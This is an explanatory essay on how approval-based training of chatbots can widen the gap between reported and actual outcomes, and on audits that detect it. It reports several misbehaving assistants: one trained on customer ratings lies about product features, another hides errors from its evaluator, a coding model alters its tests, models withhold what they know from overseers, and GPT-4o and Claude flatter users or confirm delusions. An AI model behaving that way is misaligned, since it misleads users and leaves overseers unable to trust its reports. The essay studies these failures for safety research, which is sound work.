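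Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose an attempt succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The agent does best to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves nothing in the log, so the evaluator values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. She values an attempt with visible errors at −2.5, which is its actual value. Training therefore favours the attempt, which will probably fail but shows that the agent has nothing to hide. This is overjustification. An auditor who watches only for inflated reports would miss the problem, because the gap between reported and actual value is zero even though the agent is doing 3.5 points worse than it could.

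Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same record, and RLHF selects a worse policy over one that is actually best, then the worse policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

They also tried to repair the training by telling the algorithm exactly what the simulated evaluator could see and how she interpreted it. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those results to luck. It failed in the hidden-error case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. No number of ratings of these logs can show how she would value the two kinds of success separately, but a separate check of what the agent did would help.

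### Feedback after the consequences are known

A developer can also narrow the gap by waiting. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared feedback given straight after a conversation with feedback given once the user knows how her decision turned out. The same team built the index of indifference to truth, and again used a simulated shop in which only the assistant can see the products' specifications. The researchers scored each customer's decision as follows:

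- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature she needs
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid

If she needs a television with 8K resolution, and the cheapest one costs $600 but she pays $800 for another, the score is 0.75.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the benefit to customers fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the other version, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, the customer learned whether the product met her requirement before she gave feedback. Satisfaction and benefit then rose together. Assistants trained to recommend restaurants and advise on courses showed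 a similar contrast.

The researchers explain the difference by where the customer's expectation comes from. Immediate feedback depends on how well she thinks her purchase will turn out, which the assistant can change by what it says. Under hindsight simulation, the outcome comes from a model of the world that doesn't take the assistant's claims into account, so exaggerating can't improve it. They argue that this works even if the world model contains errors, because the assistant can't influence those errors. That seems too strong, because the assistant still influences what the customer buys, so training could teach it to recommend whatever the world model overrates.

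They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
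| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical ratings before the outcome. A developer choosing between them on those ratings would have slightly favored the one that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated with actual benefit for the assistant trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate feedback.

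This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a lot when the assistant knows something the customer will find out later. It is less clear how far the method extends, because participants followed a script with assigned requirements and chose among prepared questions. People who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so a similar system might miss an assistant that discourages customers from making a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' model learned this tactic after a filter removed its false reports. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate where consequences unfold over many stages.

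### Measurement tampering and latent knowledge

An independent record is useful only if the system can't influence it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which a system makes several measurements indicate success although the intended outcome hasn't occurred. One of its four datasets consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents are shiny, whether they are hard, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is safe.

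The task is to separate such false successes from real ones. A detector can be trained on simple cases where the measurements are known to be right, and on harder cases where nobody has checked the actual outcome. One method trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, then applies it to cases where they all agree. It uses disagreement because clumsy tampering may falsify some measurements and not others. Four methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs, but no method performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the right answers on the other three datasets.

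The specialised methods did worst on the dataset that most resembles approval training, where simple baselines outperformed them. This dataset contains computer programs that pass all their tests, though some of the programs are wrong. In one example, the task is to add two numbers, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A program that doubles the first number passes both. Nobody has tampered with anything, so there are no half-successful attempts for a probe to learn from. The researchers planted the discrepancies in all four datasets by hand, so the results don't show what a model trained to pass measurements would do.

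The vault comes from a thought experiment that Christiano and colleagues published in 2021 to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has when people can't check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents about the world, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence she has. Approval training rewards both equally when the person's conclusion is right, but favors the human simulator when that conclusion is wrong. A human simulator would therefore be a natural product of approval training, even without any goal of deceiving people.

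Later researchers have mostly studied this problem by building models that withhold what they know. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises two such experiments. In one, researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared, and found that probes in the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. In the other, from 2025, models used a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it, and researchers compared ways of extracting it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to withhold an answer only when they think the overseer doesn't know it, while resisting attempts to extract it and keeping their knowledge advantage. These models are harder tests than earlier ones, but researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into them,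 as they did with the sleeper agents.

Other work tries to train models to be honest in the first place. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal diagrams to define honesty about things the user can't observe. They show that correct feedback during training can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly, but only in certain circumstances. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in use to answer as if its evaluator were ideal. All these methods depend on the model having the relevant knowledge. If an assistant recommends a supplement without tracking whether it works, it has no knowledge of the supplement's effectiveness to elicit, but a record of what happened to the people who took it would still reveal the gap between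 reported and actual outcomes.

### Honest reports that are wrong

Reported outcomes can also differ from actual outcomes when nobody is misleading anyone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

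Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the programmers thought it had taken about 80.

The programmers had no reason to lie, and the trial wasn't training the tools on their answers. They knew roughly how long each task had taken but had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The trial can't rule out that the tools' confident replies created the impression of speed. But the programmers held nearly the same opinion before they started, and experts in economics and machine learning, who weren't using the tools on these tasks, predicted even larger time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

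The outcome measure wasn't fully independent either, because the programmers reported their own time for each task. But the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in detail, about 29 per cent of the total. Reporting the time spent on one task is also much easier than judging the effect of AI over a whole study. To judge that effect, the programmers had been trying to imagine a comparison that the random assignment supplied.

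People can also underestimate how much a tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which people finished a set task 56 per cent faster but estimated the gain at about 35 per cent. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users who felt they understood their code better tended to score higher on questions about it. Even so, a systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), found that studies of coding assistants report positive effects more consistently when they rely on people's perceptions than when they use objective measures.

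METR's original figure no longer describes current tools well. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for returning participants (confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for new ones (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase). Many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably does speed these programmers up now, and by more than the raw figures suggest, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) puts this more strongly, stating that the data suggest a "material acceleration".

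The change in a gap during training is therefore more informative than its size at one moment. If programmers overestimate every version of a tool by 39 points, the error cancels when an auditor compares versions. If they overestimate the original version by 10 points and the version trained on their ratings by 39, the training is a likely cause of the increase. Approval training can also widen a gap that began as an honest mistake. If programmers gave a thumbs-up whenever a tool made them feel fast, training would favour whatever produces that feeling.

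### When outcomes are hard to measure

Good outcome data is expensive. The first METR trial paid programmers $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 before any other costs, and its confidence interval was still wide, at 2 to 39 per cent. The second trial shows that comparisons can also become harder as a technology spreads, because the people who rely on it most won't join a control group.

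It isn't always clear which outcome to measure. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because someone may use AI to quickly build a data display they would otherwise not have bothered with. METR doubts even the lower figures, partly because of what its first trial had shown about such estimates. Counting output doesn't show how much value AI adds either. In a note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) points out that an eightfold rise in the amount of code could mean that AI speeds up coding enormously but the extra code is worth little, or that the speed-up is modest and the extra code is worth a lot.

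Much of what people ask chatbots about may have no agreed outcome. A user who leaves her partner after sycophantic advice can't find out how the relationship would have gone, and two reasonable people might disagree about whether she is better off. Developers tend to fall back on data that is quick to collect. For example, OpenAI's comparison tests before the GPT-4o update measured whether users liked the new version, which is also a reported outcome.

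An outcome measure also stops being an independent check once a developer uses it as a reward. Roger and colleagues give the example of a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes tests and may learn to alter the tests. Delayed feedback has a similar weakness. If customers rate a shop's assistant a month after delivery, training on those ratings could lead it to recommend products that tend to break in the second month, even if it never represents how long they last. The shop could guard against this by inspecting a random sample of purchases after a year and keeping the results out of both training and the choice of which version to release.

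## Statistics from systems in use

A chatbot's users produce millions of conversations and ratings every day, and a developer can search these records for chatbot behaviors that no tester thought to look for. But the records mostly show what users said and liked, and rarely what they did afterward or would have believed without the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update for sycophancy, although the update had looked good on the numbers the company checked. According to OpenAI, the update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, and each had seemed beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

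An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on the reward from users' ratings. The flattering answer ends up 0.10 behind if the main reward makes up 80 per cent of the total, but 0.05 ahead if it makes up only half.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version of GPT‑4o on fixed sets of test questions in areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It also gave the version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, and the expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. It did test for hallucination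 and deception, mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong.

OpenAI's account gives some idea of how the detection methods described earlier would have done, though it doesn't address this directly. A lie probe would probably have found little, because the new version of GPT‑4o could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions without lying. The model answers without first writing out its reasoning, so a monitor would have had no reasoning to read. A staged temptation probably wouldn't have helped either, because a model can flatter users without pursuing a goal.

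Comparing the old and new versions for sycophancy would have been more useful. The change was broad enough for OpenAI to notice within days, so a standard benchmark or a sycophancy probe might well have detected it, even though benchmarks missed the narrower habits in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Before training with the combined reward, OpenAI could also have checked how it scored pairs of frank and flattering answers.

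The user trial had most of what a belief-shift audit needs. Such trials normally assign users to versions at random, so OpenAI could have asked both groups about a plan or a personal conflict before and after they discussed it with the chatbot. Instead, it measured approval, which the new training had directly rewarded. A version that had learned to please users would tend to score well whether or not it had become more helpful. Comparing actual with reported outcomes would have taken longer than the trial, because the effects of bad advice about a job or a relationship may take months to appear.

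### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be undermining its users' judgement. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. They measured this potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what she did afterwards.

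The researchers started with 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of potential harm in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, letting a mistaken statistic pass counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the transcripts.

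Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements taken from the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depended heavily on the topic. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

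When Claude seemed likely to give a user false beliefs, it usually agreed with what she already thought and rarely invented facts. Typically, she asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and she built on it in her next message. The problem grew worse over the course of most of these conversations, much as it did in the earlier simulations of a user and a sycophantic chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, the user regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message it had written. The researchers regard these figures as lower limits, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

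The method doesn't depend on Claude's intent, so it could detect harmful habits learned from human approval. But it can't show that approval training caused them, because the study included no version of Claude without that training.

### Published rates of distress and attachment

OpenAI has published comparable figures about its users' state of mind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for October 2025:

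| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. But these figures don't measure the chatbot's effect. The rate would include people who turned to ChatGPT for help because they were in distress, as well as any whose distress it made worse.

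OpenAI also estimated that a new version of GPT‑5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines in such conversations. This figure measures the model's behaviour, so it bears more directly on whether the chatbot does harm. But it depends on OpenAI's own definition of a good response, and clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

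Anthropic later studied requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from unique users in March and April 2026. A passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) reports sycophancy in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, rising to 25 per cent in those about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, after changes to its training data. These rates are much higher than those in *Who's in Charge?* partly because they cover only people seeking guidance and count ordinary flattery. They don't show that Claude became more sycophantic between the two studies.

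### Rare cases and false alarms

All these rates come from automatic classifiers, which, like the probes described earlier, can raise mostly false alarms when they look for something rare. Suppose a developer checks 1 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of the harmful conversations. Its specificity is 99 per cent, so it correctly passes 99 per cent of the harmless ones. Then:

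- correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- false flags: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7 per cent, are correct. If the developer warned or restricted every flagged user, it would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

The developer can still estimate the overall rate by correcting for the classifier's errors:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

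The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. In this example, the formula gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), which is 0.001, the correct answer.

However, the correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. If it is really 98.9 per cent but the developer uses 99 per cent in the formula, there are 10,989 false flags and the estimate is 0.0021, about twice the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1 per cent, the estimate is slightly below zero. People would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand to measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

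Sharma and colleagues compared their main classifier's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. This is reasonable agreement, but it doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly rates a conversation as severe. The classifier gave a severe rating for false beliefs to about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of those that passed the first filter. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 100 of the conversations that passed the filter, its mistakes could account for the whole figure, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule this out.

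Mistakes probably don't account for most of the severe ratings, because the summaries describe specific and consistent patterns, such as Claude confirming that a user's family and the government were spying on her. In a separate test, the first filter made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

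False alarms also make changes harder to see. If the number of harmful conversations in the example doubled to 2,000, the share flagged would rise only from 1.09 to 1.19 per cent.

### When users approve of the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8 per cent were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, for each of the three types of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it also rated conversations positively more often than average, which suggests that they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

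Users who had acted against their own values gave their conversations below-average ratings. Anthropic's summary presents this as evidence that people judge such conversations differently once they have acted on them. But the classifier counted these cases only when the user expressed regret, and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly.

If misleading replies earn more thumbs-ups than other replies to the same message, training on that approval will favour them. A developer who finds a positive link between harm and approval therefore has reason to change the reward, even without first finding evidence that the model plans to deceive.

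But Sharma and colleagues found the link by comparing conversations with different users, whereas approval training compares possible replies to the same message. A link between conversations can exist even if nobody prefers the harmful reply. Suppose 10 per cent of users are lonely and give a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time, whatever the chatbot says, while everyone else gives one 80 per cent of the time. The classifier flags 10 per cent of the lonely users' conversations and 1 per cent of the others'. Flagged conversations will then have a thumbs-up rate of 85 per cent, compared with 81 per cent overall, even though flattering a lonely user doesn't make a thumbs-up more likely.

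The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, so it isn't just a difference between topics such as relationship advice and coding. But other explanations remain, including timing. Positive ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in the first month to 83.6 per cent in the last, and potential for harm became more common over the same period. The published comparison combines all the months, so flagged conversations would have higher ratings partly because more of them came from later months. This could account for a gap of up to about 4 percentage points.

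The classifier's instructions may also contribute, because they tell it to rate a conversation as less severe if the user questions or disagrees with Claude's factual claims. Users who disagree are probably also more likely to give a thumbs-down, so the instructions themselves could link severe ratings with approval.

A further experiment avoided these problems by comparing replies to the same prompt. The researchers had a model write prompts that invited harmful replies, for example by asking for confirmation of a dubious belief, and selected 360 of these prompts. They drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then tested whether choosing the replies that a reward model scored highest would make harmful replies more common. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing replies by its scores made harmful ones neither much more nor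 much less common.

This is better evidence about selection pressure than the thumbs-up rates, although the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent. It suggests that this reward model didn't strongly favour harmful replies, but that training with it wouldn't remove them. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained directly on thumbs-ups, as OpenAI partly did with GPT‑4o. To find out, a developer could randomly show users one of two replies to the same kind of message and see which gets more thumbs-ups.

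### An audit of engagement on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared posts chosen for engagement with posts the same people said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying to a post, sharing it or lingering on it.

In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the US installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Because each person rated both sets, differences between people couldn't explain a difference in ratings between the sets. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis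 beforehand, so they couldn't choose which comparison to report after seeing the results.

Participants liked the ranked posts slightly more than the recent ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the recent political posts (by 0.18). The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47), and the ranked political posts expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that the ranking served its users well, even for political posts.

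The audit depended on a second measure that Twitter's ranking wasn't optimising. In the GPT‑4o trial, by contrast, OpenAI judged the new version by the same kind of ratings it had used in training.

Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if Twitter showed people the posts they said they wanted. For each participant, they selected the ten highest-rated posts from the roughly 20 they had collected. These posts contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's selection. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's stated preferences therefore favoured content that agreed with them. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to time spent, so training chatbots on approval can fail in the same way.

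The study was limited to one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The researchers also had only about 20 posts to choose from, so they had few chances to find civil posts from the other side that people might have liked.

### What averages hide

An average can hide serious harm to a small group, as the earlier calculation for belief-shift audits showed. Reporting results by topic helps, since they differ between relationship advice and software development. Sharma and colleagues also found that potential for harm was more common among users who showed signs of vulnerability, attachment or dependence on Claude. But a developer can only report on groups it has thought of. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the group that received harmful advice was people who like red, which a developer probably wouldn't think to check.

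Developers can also look at how harm is spread among users. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 1,000 harmful conversations. These might come from 1,000 people with one each, or from 20 people with 50 each. The overall rate is the same, but each of the 20 people has probably been harmed much more. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards, which mostly work on individual exchanges, may miss problems that develop over time. In its work on self-harm, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across many messages.

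Changes over time are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Among the rated conversations, those with potential for harm became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase developed over several months, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The increase might come from better models. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations involve potential harm, and 300 involve simple failures that get a thumbs-down. If a new model eliminates those failures and users no longer rate those conversations, the share involving potential harm rises from 2 per cent to 2.9 per cent (20 of 700), although their number hasn't changed.

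A staggered release would help to separate these explanations. The developer gives the new version to a random half of its users a month before the rest, and compares how much each group changes:

effect of the new version = change among users who have it − change among users still waiting

Suppose the share of flagged conversations rises from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent among users with the new version and from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent among users who don't have it yet. The new version accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the rise, and the rest would have happened anyway. OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update to everyone over two days, which left little time for such a comparison outside the small trial.

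Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow change. Suppose 10 per cent of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and each of ten updates adds half a percentage point. The developer would need about 57,000 replies from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such increase. A trial with 5,000 replies per version would probably miss any given increase, and after ten updates the rate would reach 15 per cent. Comparing the latest version with the original would need only about 700 replies from each for the same chance of detecting the total increase.

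A developer can make this comparison by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for a year. The comparison can also reveal effects that build up gradually, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. However, the held-out users go without improvements, including safety fixes, and the developer has to keep the old version running. The comparison also measures only the effect of the updates, so it would miss the effect of any flattery the old version had already learned. Measuring the full effect of using a chatbot would require a group that doesn't use one.

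### Who has the data

Only the developer can make most of these comparisons, because it holds the conversations and decides who gets which version. Even Anthropic's researchers had to use rated conversations to study trends, because the company keeps unrated ones for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues have published their classifier's instructions, so other developers can run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

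The figures that companies regularly publish reveal much less about harm. OpenAI reports which topics different age groups discuss with ChatGPT, with data up to September 2026. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* compares types of use between countries in the second quarter of 2026. These figures show outside researchers what people use ChatGPT for, but not whether it misleads them.

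Some outsiders have gained more access by working with a company. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI jointly studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people's wellbeing. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be harmful, or people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more. In a partnership like this, the company can decide whom to work with and what data to share.

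The Twitter audit needed less cooperation from the company because participants collected the data from their own accounts. An auditor could also ask volunteers to share their chatbot conversations, although people with the most troubling ones might be the least willing. She would also lack a good comparison. Twitter let users switch to a simple list of recent posts, but chatbot companies rarely offer a version from before approval training. A developer could help by keeping a held-out group and letting an outside auditor choose which statistics to compare. Comparing them wouldn't require the auditor to read anyone's conversations, but she would need a way to check the classifier's errors, such as a sample of conversations that users had agreed to share.
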